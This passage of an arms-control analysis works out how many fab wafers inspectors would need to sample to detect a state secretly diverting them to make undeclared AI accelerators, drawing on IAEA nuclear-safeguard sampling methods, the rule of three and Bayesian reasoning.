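This matters most for China. Epoch AI describes Huawei, which designs the country's leading AI chips, as stuck on processes in the 5 to 7 nm class. Huawei's main manufacturer, SMIC, does not publish the yield or wafer capacity of those processes, so any worked example has to assume both. A Chinese fab that starts 25,000 wafers a month, the size of one TSMC phase, and has a 30% yield on reticle-sized dies would get nine accelerators from each wafer. Making 100,000 accelerators would take 3.7% of its annual output of 300,000 wafers, eight times the share in the reference case.

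| Fab | Yield | Accelerators per wafer | Wafers for 100,000 accelerators | Share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference fab | 60% | 18 | 5,556 | 0.46% |
| Reference fab, high yield | 85% | 25 | 4,000 | 0.33% |
| Reference fab, low yield | 30% | 9 | 11,111 | 0.93% |
| One phase | 60% | 18 | 5,556 | 1.9% |
| TSMC's 3 nm node | 60% | 18 | 5,556 | 0.26% |
| Chinese fab (assumed figures) | 30% | 9 | 11,111 | 3.7% |

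The difference is even larger when measured by computing power. If the Chinese accelerator were only as fast as an H100, the state would need 230,000 of them to match 100,000 B200s. That would take about 25,600 wafers, or 8.5% of the fab's output. Even matching the Horinger data centre's 81,000 H100-equivalents would take 9,000 wafers, or 3%. Huawei would also need enough high-bandwidth memory, which Epoch AI considers its main constraint for now.

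The low-yield fab could, however, blame missing products on scrap more convincingly. If it routinely throws away most of its large dies, another bad month would raise less suspicion than it would at a fab with a mature process. But scrap would only explain the missing phone processors, and inspectors would be just as likely to sample the diverted wafers.

To be cautious, inspectors should assume the highest yield the fab could plausibly achieve, counting any faulty dies that a state might still use, even if the fab reports a poor yield. If they plan to catch a diversion of 11,111 wafers and the true yield is 60%, the violator can make 100,000 accelerators with half that many wafers.

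### The comparison with nuclear safeguards

Nuclear inspectors solved a similar problem by agreeing on a "significant quantity", which the IAEA defines as roughly the amount of nuclear material from which a state might be able to make one bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235. The figures allow for material that a state would lose during manufacture. For comparison, the Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium.

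The IAEA plans inspections to have a good chance of noticing when a significant quantity is missing, because it can't promise to notice the loss of every gram from a plant that handles tonnes. It also sets a deadline for detection, which is about a month for fresh plutonium or highly enriched uranium because a state could turn either into a weapon quickly. A goal quantity for accelerators would have the same use and would also need a deadline. A sampling plan that is likely to find a diversion within a year may be too slow if the violator can finish a prohibited training run in five days.

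A wafer, like low-enriched uranium, is a few steps away from being useful. The significant quantity for low-enriched uranium is 75 kg of uranium-235 instead of 25 kg, because a state would have to enrich it further before using it in a bomb. The 60% yield accounts for losses from wafers, just as the significant quantity for plutonium includes an allowance for losses.

The analogy fails because physics sets a minimum amount of material for a bomb, but nothing comparable sets a minimum number of chips for a dangerous AI system. A state with 1 kg of plutonium cannot make up for the missing 7 kg by waiting, whereas a state with 1,000 accelerators can perform as many operations in ten months as 10,000 can in one, provided it can keep them running. Any goal quantity for chips therefore includes an assumption about how long the violator is willing to wait.

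The number of chips a violator needs also falls as chips improve. The 230,000 H100-equivalents that take 5,556 wafers of B200s would take only about 1,500 wafers of Rubins at the same 18 chips per wafer, or 0.13% of the reference fab's output. Better algorithms would reduce the number further because, as Scher and colleagues point out, models trained with a fixed amount of computation become rapidly more capable over time. If algorithms halved the computation needed for some dangerous capability every year, after two years the violator would need fewer than 400 wafers of Rubins, or 0.03% of the fab's output.

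Counting H100-equivalents instead of chips would correct for faster chips but not for better algorithms. For a state that mainly wants to run many AI agents, it would also miss some of the improvement in hardware. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The first figure is higher because Epoch AI tried to count memory and the links between chips as well as raw speed.

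If the agreement stops rivals from building larger data centres, a state that only wants to keep up with them would need fewer chips each year, because chips and algorithms keep improving. If the rivals are still building, it might need more each year, because the largest data centres keep growing. The IAEA has used nearly the same significant quantities for decades, but an AI agreement would have to lower its goal quantity every year or two, and the fabs would have to accept more inspections each time.

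## How many wafers must inspectors sample to catch the diversion?

Inspectors who check 647 of the reference fab's 1.2 million wafers a year, or about 54 a month, have a 95% chance of catching a state that makes 100,000 undeclared accelerators in that year. They would need to check about ten times as many wafers to catch a state that makes 10,000, and twelve times as many a month to catch the 100,000-accelerator diversion within its first month instead of its first year.

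All these numbers assume that inspectors recognise every diverted wafer they draw.

### The chance of drawing no diverted wafer

Suppose the fab finishes N wafers and diverts d of them. An inspector who draws one wafer at random has a (N − d)/N chance of getting a correctly labelled one. Making 100,000 accelerators takes 5,556 diverted wafers, so in the reference case that chance is 1,194,444 in 1,200,000, or 99.54%.

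The inspector sets the wafer aside and draws again, this time from 1,199,999 wafers, of which 1,194,443 are correctly labelled. The chance of drawing n wafers without finding a diverted one is the product of n such fractions:

P = (N − d)/N × (N − d − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − d − n + 1)/(N − n + 1)

Each fraction is close to one, but their product falls to 63% after 100 draws, 25% after 300, and just under 5% after 646.

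Statisticians call this the hypergeometric distribution, and usually explain it with coloured balls drawn from an urn without replacement. Other arms control inspections can use the same mathematics. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026) applies it to a search for nuclear warheads hidden among the satellites of a large constellation.

The formula depends on how many wafers are diverted, not on where they are in the list. A fab would probably divert whole lots of 25, but this makes no difference if inspectors pick each wafer separately and at random. Taking every 1,855th wafer would give a sample of the same size, but a fab that worked out the pattern could place its diverted wafers between the sampled ones.

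To be certain of finding at least one diverted wafer, inspectors would have to check 1,194,445 wafers, one more than the number of correctly labelled ones. If they accept a 5% chance of finding none, they can check less than 0.1% as many.

### The IAEA's approximation

The exact formula has no simple solution for n, but a computer can try successive values until the chance of missing the diversion is low enough. Wendelberger's *Exact Sample Size for Special Nuclear Material Inventory Verification* provides code that does this for the nuclear inventories at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The IAEA uses a shortcut that works on a pocket calculator.

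If inspectors draw n of the N wafers, each diverted wafer has a chance of n/N of being in the sample and a chance of 1 − n/N of escaping. If the diverted wafers escaped independently of one another, the chance that all d of them escape would be (1 − n/N)<sup>d</sup>. Let β be the chance of missing the diversion that inspectors are willing to accept. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives

n = N(1 − β<sup>1/d</sup>)

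The agency's safeguards glossary, IAEA (2022), gives this formula and rounds both d and n up to whole numbers.

Whether inspectors pick one diverted wafer slightly affects their chance of picking the others. If one is missed, all n picks fall on the remaining wafers, so each of the other diverted wafers is slightly more likely to be picked. The shortcut therefore slightly overstates the chance of missing every diverted wafer, and inspectors who use it take slightly more samples than they need.

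An older technical manual, IAEA (1982), gives a correction that amounts to replacing N with N − (d − 1)/2. In the reference case, this lowers the result from 646.9 to 645.4, so after rounding up, inspectors need 646 wafers instead of 647. The exact formula also gives 646.

In *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, Krieger and Burr found that the exact calculation requires the same number of samples as the IAEA's formula, or up to three fewer, in every case relevant to nuclear safeguards. A fab makes far more wafers in a year than a nuclear plant has containers, but the result should still hold because the manual's correction removes at most 1.5 samples at a 95% detection probability, or 2.3 at 99%, however large the fab is.

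In a later paper with the same title, Wendelberger (2022) warns that some approximations in use can give too small a sample, which would leave an auditor overconfident. The earlier paper shows one way this can happen. If 3% of a stock of 78 items are defective, the average number of defects is 2.34, and putting 2.34 into the exact formula without rounding it gives a sample of 56 when the right answer is 58. Rounding matters much less when the state has to divert thousands of wafers.

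### The 100,000-accelerator case

The full calculation for the reference case has four steps:

1. At 18 accelerators per wafer, 100,000 accelerators take 5,556 wafers, so d = 5,556.
2. For a 95% detection probability, β is 0.05, and 0.05<sup>1/5,556</sup> is 0.999461.
3. Subtracting this from one gives the sampling fraction, 0.000539, or 0.054%.
4. Multiplying by 1.2 million wafers gives 646.9, which rounds up to 647.

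Inspectors could take 54 wafers a month, which makes 648 a year. For every wafer they check, about 1,850 others leave the fab unexamined.

A sample of 647 wafers contains three diverted wafers on average (647 × 5,556 ÷ 1.2 million ≈ 3.0). When the average is three, the chance of finding none is about e<sup>−3</sup>, or 5%. Inspectors can therefore estimate the sample they need for a 95% detection probability by dividing three by the share of wafers that the state diverts. Here that gives 3 ÷ 0.00463, or about 648.

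The rule explains why the sample is not much larger than samples in nuclear safeguards. The 1982 manual describes a plant with 12,000 containers, each holding 20 kg of uranium. To steal 1,500 kg, a state would have to empty 75 containers, or 0.63%, and inspectors would need to check 470 for a 95% chance of finding an empty one. The reference fab has a hundred times as many items, but its sample is only 38% larger because the state has to divert a similar share of them.

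### Four goals and three detection probabilities

The table gives the sample for each goal quantity, using the IAEA's formula and rounding up.

| Undeclared accelerators a year | Diverted wafers | Sample for 90% detection | Sample for 95% detection | Sample for 99% detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 56 | 48,341 | 62,508 | 94,734 |
| 10,000 | 556 | 4,960 | 6,449 | 9,899 |
| 100,000 | 5,556 | 498 | 647 | 995 |
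| 1 million | 55,556 | 50 | 65 | 100 |

The required sample size depends much more on the goal quantity than on the detection probability. Cutting the goal quantity to a tenth makes the sample about ten times larger, while raising the detection probability from 90% to 99% only doubles it.

For a 95% chance of catching the diversion, inspectors must sample little more than one wafer a week for the highest goal and fewer than two a day for the 100,000 goal. The 10,000 goal requires about 18 a day, which would need a permanent team at the fab but is still only 0.5% of its output. The lowest goal requires 171 a day, or 5.2% of output. Checking that many would be like running a second quality-control department, and might be realistic only if a machine could do it on the production line.

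The right detection probability depends partly on what would deter a violator. The IAEA's glossary lists 20%, 50% and 90% as the common low, medium and high levels, so 95% is strict by nuclear standards. Inspectors would need to sample only 150 wafers a year for a 50% chance of detecting the 100,000-accelerator diversion, and 49 for a 20% chance.

A state that repeated the violation every year would face the same risk each time. If inspectors sampled 150 wafers a year, its chance of exposure would be 75% after two years and 88% after three. That might well deter a government with a lot to lose from being caught, but not one that needs the chips only once and expects to finish using them before anyone responds.

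### Larger fabs need larger samples

For a fixed goal quantity, the required sample grows in proportion to the fab's output, because the same 5,556 diverted wafers make up a smaller share of a larger fab's output.

| Output | Wafers a year | Share diverted for 100,000 accelerators | Sample for 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| One phase (25,000 a month) | 300,000 | 1.9% | 162 |
| Reference fab (100,000 a month) | 1.2 million | 0.46% | 647 |
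| TSMC's 3 nm node (180,000 a month) | 2.16 million | 0.26% | 1,165 |
| TSMC's 2 nm and 3 nm nodes, forecast for 2028 (400,000 a month) | 4.8 million | 0.12% | 2,588 |

The sampling fraction is 0.054% in every row. Even in the last row, inspectors would check only about seven wafers a day.

This differs from opinion polls, where a sample of a thousand people works about as well for a large country as for a small one. Polls measure a percentage, and some nuclear inventory rules likewise limit the percentage of defective items. Wendelberger's tables follow US Department of Energy standards, which for one category of material require 95% confidence that no more than 5% of the items are defective. The required sample rises to 59 for a stock of 4,234 items and stays there for stocks of up to 10 million.

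Copying that rule in a fab would be a serious mistake. Inspectors would check 59 wafers a year and could rely on finding a diversion only if it reached 5% of output. At the reference fab, that is 60,000 wafers, or 1.08 million accelerators. At TSMC's 3 nm node, it would be nearly two million accelerators. A treaty that set its goal as a percentage of production would allow larger violations as fabs added capacity.

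The sample also depends on how many working chips a state can get from each wafer. At the high yield of 85%, the state needs only 4,000 wafers, so inspectors planning for this would have to check 899 wafers a year instead of 647.

Faster chips and better algorithms have a larger effect. If the state made Rubins and needed only about 1,500 wafers, inspectors would have to sample about 2,400. If better algorithms then cut the state's needs to 400 wafers, they would have to sample about 9,000. An agreement that kept the sample at 647 would lose most of its value within a few years.

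### Dividing the sample among several sites

Because the sample is proportional to output, inspectors can divide it among sites with little change in the total. If a country has four sites that each start 25,000 wafers a month, taking 162 wafers a year from each makes 648, almost the same as for a single fab that starts 100,000 a month.

If the state splits its diversion of 5,556 wafers equally among four sites, inspectors have only a 53% chance of finding a diverted wafer at any given site. But the state escapes detection only if inspectors miss the diversion at all four, and the chance of that is 0.47<sup>4</sup>, or 5%.

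The 1982 manual shows that the same is true however the state divides the diversion. In its example, a state wants to divert a total of 1,500 kg of uranium from a plant with seven separate stocks. Three ways of spreading the diversion across the stocks have a 4.3%, 4.4% and 4.9% chance of escaping detection, all just below the 5% that the inspectors accepted. The manual also treats inspection as a game, in which the state picks the split that is hardest to detect and the inspectors choose their samples to limit its chance of escape. This method gives almost the same samples.

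A state would therefore gain nothing against random sampling by making 90,000 accelerators at each of the four sites to stay below a goal of 100,000 per site. It would have to divert 20,000 wafers, and its chance of escaping all four samples would be about 1 in 50,000.

Inspectors need to sample about the same fraction of wafers at every site, since a state would otherwise make undeclared accelerators at the site they check least. If one site gets more accelerators from each wafer, inspectors should sample a larger fraction there.

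### The price of speed

Inspectors with a 95% chance of catching the diversion within a year may still catch it too late. If the state diverts wafers at a steady rate and inspectors check 54 a month, they have a 22% chance of catching it within the first month, 53% within three months and 78% within six.

Faster detection requires more sampling. A violator who diverts wafers at a steady rate takes 463 of the 100,000 wafers the fab finishes in a month. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of those within the month, inspectors need to check 645 wafers every month.

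| Deadline for detecting a steady diversion | Wafers finished | Wafers diverted | Sample in that period | Sample in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 1.2 million | 5,556 | 647 | 647 |
| Three months | 300,000 | 1,389 | 647 | 2,588 |
| One month | 100,000 | 463 | 645 | 7,740 |
| One week | 23,077 | 107 | 638 | About 33,200 |

The number of wafers inspectors must sample per period hardly changes with the deadline, because each period's sample has to contain about three diverted wafers on average. Halving the deadline therefore doubles the number they must sample over a year.

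But inspectors may not need to catch the diversion within a month. After one month the steady violator has enough wafers for only about 8,300 accelerators, so a one-month deadline amounts to a much lower goal quantity. If 8,300 accelerators would be dangerous, inspectors should have chosen a lower goal from the start; otherwise, they can wait longer.

A state in a hurry might instead divert all 5,556 wafers in a single month. These would be 5.6% of that month's output, and the usual 54 samples would have a 95% chance of including at least one. The annual plan is therefore fast enough to catch a sudden diversion, provided that inspectors spread their sample evenly over the year.

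Nuclear inspectors make a similar distinction. In its glossary, the IAEA calls the sudden removal of a significant quantity an abrupt diversion, and the removal of small amounts that add up to that quantity a protracted diversion. The timeliness part of the agency's inspection goal concerns abrupt diversion. A chip agreement could follow that model and require detection within a month for a sudden diversion of 5,556 wafers and within a year for a gradual one. Taking 54 samples a month would satisfy both requirements.

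The deadline should also reflect how long the state needs to turn wafers into a working cluster. The nuclear equivalent in the glossary is conversion time, which is one to three weeks for pure plutonium compounds and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. A diverted wafer must still be cut into chips, which are then packaged and installed in a data centre. Checking wafers at the fab therefore gives inspectors more time than looking for finished chips, which may already be in use when found.

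Inspectors who aim to detect a very small diversion must sample many wafers even if the diversion is sudden. A thousand B200s, which could complete a prohibited training run in about five days, take only 56 wafers to make. If the state made them all in one month, inspectors would have to check about 5,200 of that month's 100,000 wafers, or 5.2%, for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 56.

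### Earlier estimates for finished chips

Two papers from 2023 made similar calculations for finished AI chips. The more detailed one, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), proposes that AI chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model held in their memory. Inspectors looking for an illegal training run would choose chips at random from a complete list and read their snapshots. One snapshot from any chip that took part in the run would be enough to expose it.

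With some of the letters changed, Shavit's equation is

s = (m/T) × ln β / ln(1 − q × H/(aTC))

Here s is the number of chips to inspect in each monitoring period of m days, and β is again the accepted chance of missing the violation. The training run requires H operations and lasts T days. Each chip performs a operations per day, so the run needs H/(aT) chips. Dividing that by C, the number of chips on the list, gives the share of listed chips that the run uses. The factor q is the chance that a chip has saved at least one snapshot during the monitoring period. Shavit assumes one snapshot every ten days on average and a monitoring period of 30 days, which makes q about 95%.

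This is nearly the same calculation as for wafers. The main differences are the allowance for missing snapshots and the assumption that inspectors may draw the same chip twice. Allowing repeated draws in the reference fab would reduce the sample only from 647 to 646.

Shavit tabulates the result for a 90% detection probability and training runs that last a year on H100s at full speed:

| Operations in the training run | H100s needed for a year | Inspections a year, from 100,000 chips | Inspections a year, from 10 million chips |
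|---|---|---|---|
| 3.14 × 10<sup>23</sup> (GPT-3) | 10 | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| 9.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 314 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.27 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 4,030 | 60 | 6,020 |
| 1.3 × 10<sup>28</sup> | 412,000 | Not given | 58 |

As with wafers, the sample grows in proportion to the number of items on the list and shrinks as the violation gets larger. Shavit also finds that using fewer chips for longer lowers a violator's chance of detection by less than 5%, even for a run a hundred times as long. Spreading out the diversion doesn't help a fab either. If the state takes four years to divert its 5,556 wafers, inspectors who keep sampling 54 wafers a month still have a 95% chance of catching it by the end, although only 53% in the first year.

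Shavit then imagines a world with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Catching a run of about 10<sup>25</sup> operations anywhere in the world would take 232,000 chip inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would require 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the IAEA had in 2021.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* gives the other estimate. Baker assumes that a serious violation takes between 10,000 and 100,000 chips for a year, that the world has 2.5 billion chips that could be used for one, and that inspectors want a 90% chance of finding at least one of the chips involved. Under these assumptions, inspectors would need 58,000 inspections a year for a 100,000-chip violation and 580,000 for a 10,000-chip one.

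The arithmetic is right. If 100,000 of 2.5 billion chips are involved, their share is 0.004%, and ln(0.1)/ln(1 − 0.00004) is 57,564. For 10,000 chips the same formula gives 575,646.

Baker chose 2.5 billion as an extreme figure to show that inspections would remain manageable even if chip production grew enormously. Baker estimates that IAEA inspectors examine about 140,000 items a year, assuming they visit 80% of some 700 facilities and check 250 items at each. The highest estimate for chips is about four times that.

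### How chip numbers have changed since 2023

Shavit's figure of 10 million chips was more than five times the world's stock in 2022. Companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and the total is probably around 53 million at the end of 2026. Shavit's equation multiplies the number of chips by their speed, so H100-equivalents are the right unit for updating it. The 10 million faster chips Shavit imagined would equal 30 million H100-equivalents, a total the world has already passed.

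With 53 million H100-equivalents, inspectors would need to check about 410,000 chips a year to catch a run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations. To enforce the limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, they would need to check about four million. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would take 4,000 inspectors, so sampling alone looks like an unrealistic way to enforce such a strict limit. Catching a run of 1.3 × 10<sup>28</sup> operations would still take only about 300 inspections.

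Baker's estimate needs the opposite adjustment, because it uses 2.5 billion chips, nearly 50 times the current total. With 53 million chips, the formula gives about 1,200 to 12,200 inspections a year. Even that range is probably too high, because many newer chips count as more than one H100-equivalent, so there are fewer physical chips.

To have a 90% chance of detecting a diversion of 100,000 accelerators, inspectors would need to check about 1,200 chips from the world's stock or 498 wafers from the reference fab. The wafer sample is smaller only because 100,000 accelerators would be a larger share of the fab's maximum annual output of 21.6 million than of the world's stock of 53 million.

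Sampling finished chips can work well when the missing ones are in a registry. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests that the US government keep a registry of exported chips and ask owners at short notice to send in randomly chosen ones by serial number. Epoch AI counts allegations that almost 300,000 H100-equivalents had gone missing or been diverted by the end of 2025. If the registry held all 20 million H100-equivalents sold by then, the missing ones would make up 1.5% of it, and a random sample of 200 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

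A chip from a diverted wafer would have no serial number in the registry, so no request could name it.

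## How many chips could slip past a given sampling plan?

If inspectors check 0.3% of a fab's wafers, a violator can expect to get about 6,000 undeclared accelerators past them before they sample a diverted wafer. The violator has a 5% chance of getting 18,000 past them. These numbers don't depend on the fab's size, as long as inspectors check the same fraction of wafers.

The number of wafers inspectors can check may depend on their budget and on how much disruption the fab will accept. They then need to know what they can rule out if that sample turns up nothing wrong. The reference fab finishes 100,000 wafers each month, so 0.3% is 300 wafers a month, or about ten a day.

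### The chance that a wafer escapes

If inspectors sample a fraction f of the wafers, each diverted wafer escapes with probability 1 − f, which is 99.7% here. In the IAEA's approximation, the probability that all d diverted wafers escape is (1 − f)<sup>d</sup>. The fab's total output doesn't appear in that formula because the sample grows in proportion to output.

Suppose a violator diverts one wafer after another until inspectors draw one, and let E be the average number that escape first. The first wafer escapes with probability 1 − f. If it does, the violator is one wafer ahead and faces the same odds as before. So

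E = (1 − f)(1 + E)

which gives E = (1 − f)/f. At 0.3%, that is 0.997/0.003, or about 332 wafers. At 18 accelerators per wafer, the violator gets 5,982 accelerators.

The number of wafers that get through depends heavily on luck. Half of all violators would get no more than about 231 through, while a few would get several times the average. The chance that 997 diverted wafers in a row all escape is 0.997<sup>997</sup>, or about 5%, and that many wafers would be enough for about 18,000 accelerators.

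An agreement should specify the fraction of wafers to inspect, not a fixed number. If inspectors check 300 of the 25,000 wafers that a single fab phase starts each month, or 1.2%, a violator has a 5% chance of making about 4,500 accelerators undetected. If they spread the same 300 checks over TSMC's entire 3 nm production of 180,000 wafers a month, the violator has the same chance of making about 32,000.

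### The rule of three

Doctors face the same problem when none of their patients has yet had a particular complication. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, remind surgeons that the risk may still not be zero. If none of n patients has had the complication, and n is more than 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3/n. A surgeon who has done 300 operations without the complication therefore can't rule out a rate of 1%.

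This three is the same number that inspectors can divide by the diverted share to find their sample size. Its exact value is −ln 0.05, or about 2.996, for a 95% chance of detection. It becomes 0.7 for a 50% chance, 2.3 for 90% and 4.6 for 99%.

If inspectors sample 300 of the 100,000 wafers a fab produces in a month and all are correctly labelled, they can rule out, at 95% confidence, that the fab diverted more than 1% of that output, or 1,000 wafers. Dividing three by the sampling fraction gives the same limit (3/0.003 = 1,000).

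The IAEA's 1982 manual has a more exact formula for the largest number of defects, U, that a clean sample of n items from a stock of N leaves possible:

U = ½ × (1 − β<sup>1/n</sup>) × (2N − n + 1)

In the manual's example, inspectors check 48 of 360 items at a nuclear fuel plant and find no defects. They can then be 95% confident that the stock contains no more than 21 defective items. The rule of three would give 22.5, which is slightly too high because the inspectors have already checked more than an eighth of the stock. If inspectors sample 300 of the fab's 100,000 wafers and find no undeclared accelerators, the manual's formula gives an upper limit of 992 undeclared wafers at the same confidence level.

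For a whole year, in which inspectors check 3,600 of 1.2 million wafers, the limit is 997 wafers. The limit on total diversion is therefore about the same after a clean year as after a clean month, even though the fab has made twelve times as many wafers. After ten clean years at the same sampling fraction, it would still be about 1,000 wafers in total.

If inspectors checked only ten wafers a year, finding no diverted wafers would rule out only diversions of more than 26% of the fab's output, or 5.6 million accelerators. Checking a "small number" of chips, as Scher and Thiergart propose, makes more sense for confirming a design, because a fault in a design normally appears in every chip the fab makes from it.

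All of this requires a random sample. The manual warns inspectors not to choose the easiest items to reach, since a violator would then falsify the others, and not to trust their own ability to pick at random. It also tells them never to reuse a list of random numbers at the same plant.

### What gets through at each sampling fraction

The table shows how many accelerators a violator could make before inspectors had a 50% or 95% chance of sampling at least one diverted wafer. The figures are rounded to two significant digits, and each accelerator counts as 2.3 H100-equivalents.

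| Sampling fraction | Wafers checked a month | Accelerators, 50% detection | H100-equivalents, 50% detection | Accelerators, 95% detection | H100-equivalents, 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 50 | 25,000 | 57,000 | 110,000 | 250,000 |
| 0.3% | 300 | 4,200 | 9,600 | 18,000 | 41,000 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 1,200 | 2,900 | 5,400 | 12,000 |
| 5% | 5,000 | 250 | 580 | 1,000 | 2,400 |

Sampling 0.05% of wafers is nearly enough for the goal quantity of 100,000 accelerators, but it gives inspectors only a 24% chance of catching a state that makes 10,000. Sampling 0.3% raises that chance to 81% and makes inspectors almost certain to catch a state that makes 100,000. At 1%, the chance of catching a state that makes 10,000 rises above 99%. Only the 5% plan comes close to a 95% chance of catching a state that makes 1,000.

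The 18,000 accelerators that might get past a 0.3% sample would have about 3% of the computing power of Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre, which is too little for a state to match the leading AI companies. But at half of peak speed, they could complete a training run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the limit in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, in about seven hours. A 0.3% sample therefore protects fairly well against a secret frontier cluster but poorly against a secret breach of that limit.

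Sampling any fraction below 100% lets a predictable number of chips through, so it can stop working when the agreement tries to prevent smaller violations. Koopmanschap and Barten describe chip tracking as in principle "threshold-agnostic", meaning that it doesn't have this limit. That may be true if inspectors follow every chip from the fab onwards.

Other methods might find some of those chips later. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably detect data centres above 10 MW, which they equate to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but might miss smaller ones. A state would have to divert about 242 wafers to reach that size, and at a 0.3% sampling fraction it would have roughly even odds of doing so undetected. For a 95% chance of catching it before then, inspectors would need to check about 1.2% of wafers, or 1,230 a month. Even then, a state that got more wafers through could divide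 the chips among several small sites, which satellites might miss.

A very large sample may not be worth the cost while many older chips are unaccounted for. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an Epoch AI count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, and conclude that hundreds of thousands to millions of them have no known owner. A state that could quietly buy 18,000 of those would have little reason to risk diverting wafers. The case for checking 1% or 5% is stronger once an agreement has brought most existing chips under control.

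The number of accelerators that escape detection also depends on yield. Norman, Krieger and Burr (2017), in *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans*, study a related complication in nuclear safeguards. The IAEA's sampling plans assume that every item in a group contains the same mass of nuclear material. If the masses vary, the number of items a state must falsify becomes uncertain, and so does the sample size inspectors need.

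Differences between individual wafers should mostly average out over a diversion of 1,000 wafers, but a mistake about the average yield would not. If the average were 25 accelerators per wafer, the 997 wafers would make about 25,000 accelerators instead of 18,000.

### When results come late

These figures assume that inspectors recognise a diverted wafer as soon as they draw it. If they have to wait 30 days for laboratory results, a state diverting 463 wafers a month, enough for 100,000 accelerators a year, could make about 8,300 more accelerators in the meantime. With a 0.3% sample, the number it can expect to make before detection rises from 6,000 to about 14,300. The number it has a 5% chance of at least reaching rises from 18,000 to about 26,300.

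A larger sample would not reduce the 8,300 accelerators this state would make while the laboratory worked. It would reduce only the number made earlier. With a 5% sample, about 19 wafers, enough for 340 accelerators, would get through on average before inspectors sampled one. Inspectors who now check 0.3% of wafers would do better to speed up the laboratory than to take a larger sample. Getting results in a week would reduce the average total by about 6,400 accelerators, while checking 1% of wafers would reduce it by about 4,200.

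Delay is much more helpful to a violator who diverts wafers quickly. If a state diverted 5,556 wafers in a single month, inspectors checking 0.3% of wafers would draw a diverted one within about two days on average. But they would not have the result for another 30 days, and by then the state would have diverted enough wafers for all 100,000 accelerators.

Inspectors could prevent this by requiring the fab to keep every wafer on site until the results for that day's sample arrived, so that diverted wafers made during the delay would still be in storage. But with a 30-day wait, the fab would have to store about 100,000 finished wafers, and its customers would get all their chips a month late. A one-day check would require storing only about 3,300.

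If the fab won't hold its wafers, inspectors can allow for the delay by designing their sampling plan to detect a smaller diversion. Shavit suggests something similar for training runs. A snapshot taken before a run passes the legal limit doesn't show a violation, so Shavit's sampling plan guarantees detection only for runs at least twice the limit. To catch a run before it breaks the rules, inspectors can sample continuously and set their detection threshold at a fraction of the limit.

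If the fab steadily diverts 5,556 wafers a year, a 30-day delay means that inspectors must sample at least one of the first 5,093 diverted wafers. To have a 95% chance of doing so, they would need to check 706 wafers a year instead of 647.

### What inspectors can conclude from a clean result

A 95% detection probability means that inspectors have a 95% chance of catching a fab that cheats. The chance that a fab with a clean result is honest is a different quantity, because it also depends on how likely the fab was to cheat and how many wafers it would have diverted.

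Suppose that 20 of 100 fabs each divert 1,000 wafers and the other 80 are honest. Inspectors who check 0.3% of the wafers at every fab catch 19 of the 20 violators on average. That leaves 81 fabs with clean results, of which 80 are honest, so a fab with a clean result has almost a 99% chance of being honest. If 80 of the fabs had each diverted 1,000 wafers, the same inspections would have missed four of them on average. Only 20 of the 24 fabs with clean results would then be honest, so a fab with a clean result would have an 83% chance of being honest.

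A clean result is much less reassuring when diversions are small. If the 20 violators each diverted 100 wafers, inspectors would catch only about five of them. Of the 95 fabs with clean results, 15 would be violators, so a clean result would lower the chance that a fab was cheating only from 20% to 16%. A violator who knows the sampling fraction has a good reason to keep the diversion this small.

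The general method is Bayes' theorem, which combines a prior estimate with new evidence. Dixon (1982), in *A Bayesian Approach to the Evaluation of Nuclear Material Safeguards Activities*, proposes using it to estimate how much nuclear material is missing, instead of giving a yes-or-no answer on whether any is. This requires knowing how likely each inspection result would be for every possible missing amount. For wafers, the likelihood of a clean result when d wafers have been diverted is (1 − f)<sup>d</sup>. At a sampling fraction f of 0.3%, it is 74% for 100 diverted wafers, 22% for 500, 5% for 1,000 and 0.2% for 2,000.

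The prior estimate matters a lot when inspectors have found nothing. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new contrast agent for medical scans that has caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The rule of three allows a risk of up to 1.8%, twelve times the known risk of the old agent. A doctor who, before seeing these results, expected the two agents to be about equally risky and was 95% sure that the new one was at most five times as risky would now estimate the risk at 0.02%.

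Winkler and colleagues also warn that an upper limit chosen out of caution can mislead. In a programme screening newborns for a metabolic disorder, the first positive result came after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule of three's upper limit for the false-positive rate gave that baby a 1.8% chance of having the disorder. A more realistic estimate gave 5.3%, so the cautious limit made the disorder seem much less likely.

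A government could make a similar mistake by treating the 18,000 accelerators as a best guess for every fab. That is the most a rival's fab could plausibly have diverted after a clean inspection, and the likely number may be zero. A government that made this mistake might decide to make secret chips of its own. States have more reason to break an agreement first when they expect others to do so, which *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* lists as one danger of weak verification.

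The same paper reports that the strongest nuclear verification systems have had no known major failures and caught every known attempt at a serious violation. But by its count there were at most a few such attempts. If there were three, a system with a 37% chance of catching each would still have a 5% chance of catching all three.

Nuclear inspectors use more than samples to decide whether a state is honest. The IAEA's glossary describes a "broader conclusion" that all of a state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use, which the agency draws only after evaluating all the relevant information it has. It can then inspect some facilities less intensively than its standard criteria require. In Bayesian terms, the agency checks less where its prior probability of cheating is lower. A chip agreement could do the same, but a state with a good record could then divert more wafers at the same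 risk of being caught.

### How much risk the violator will accept

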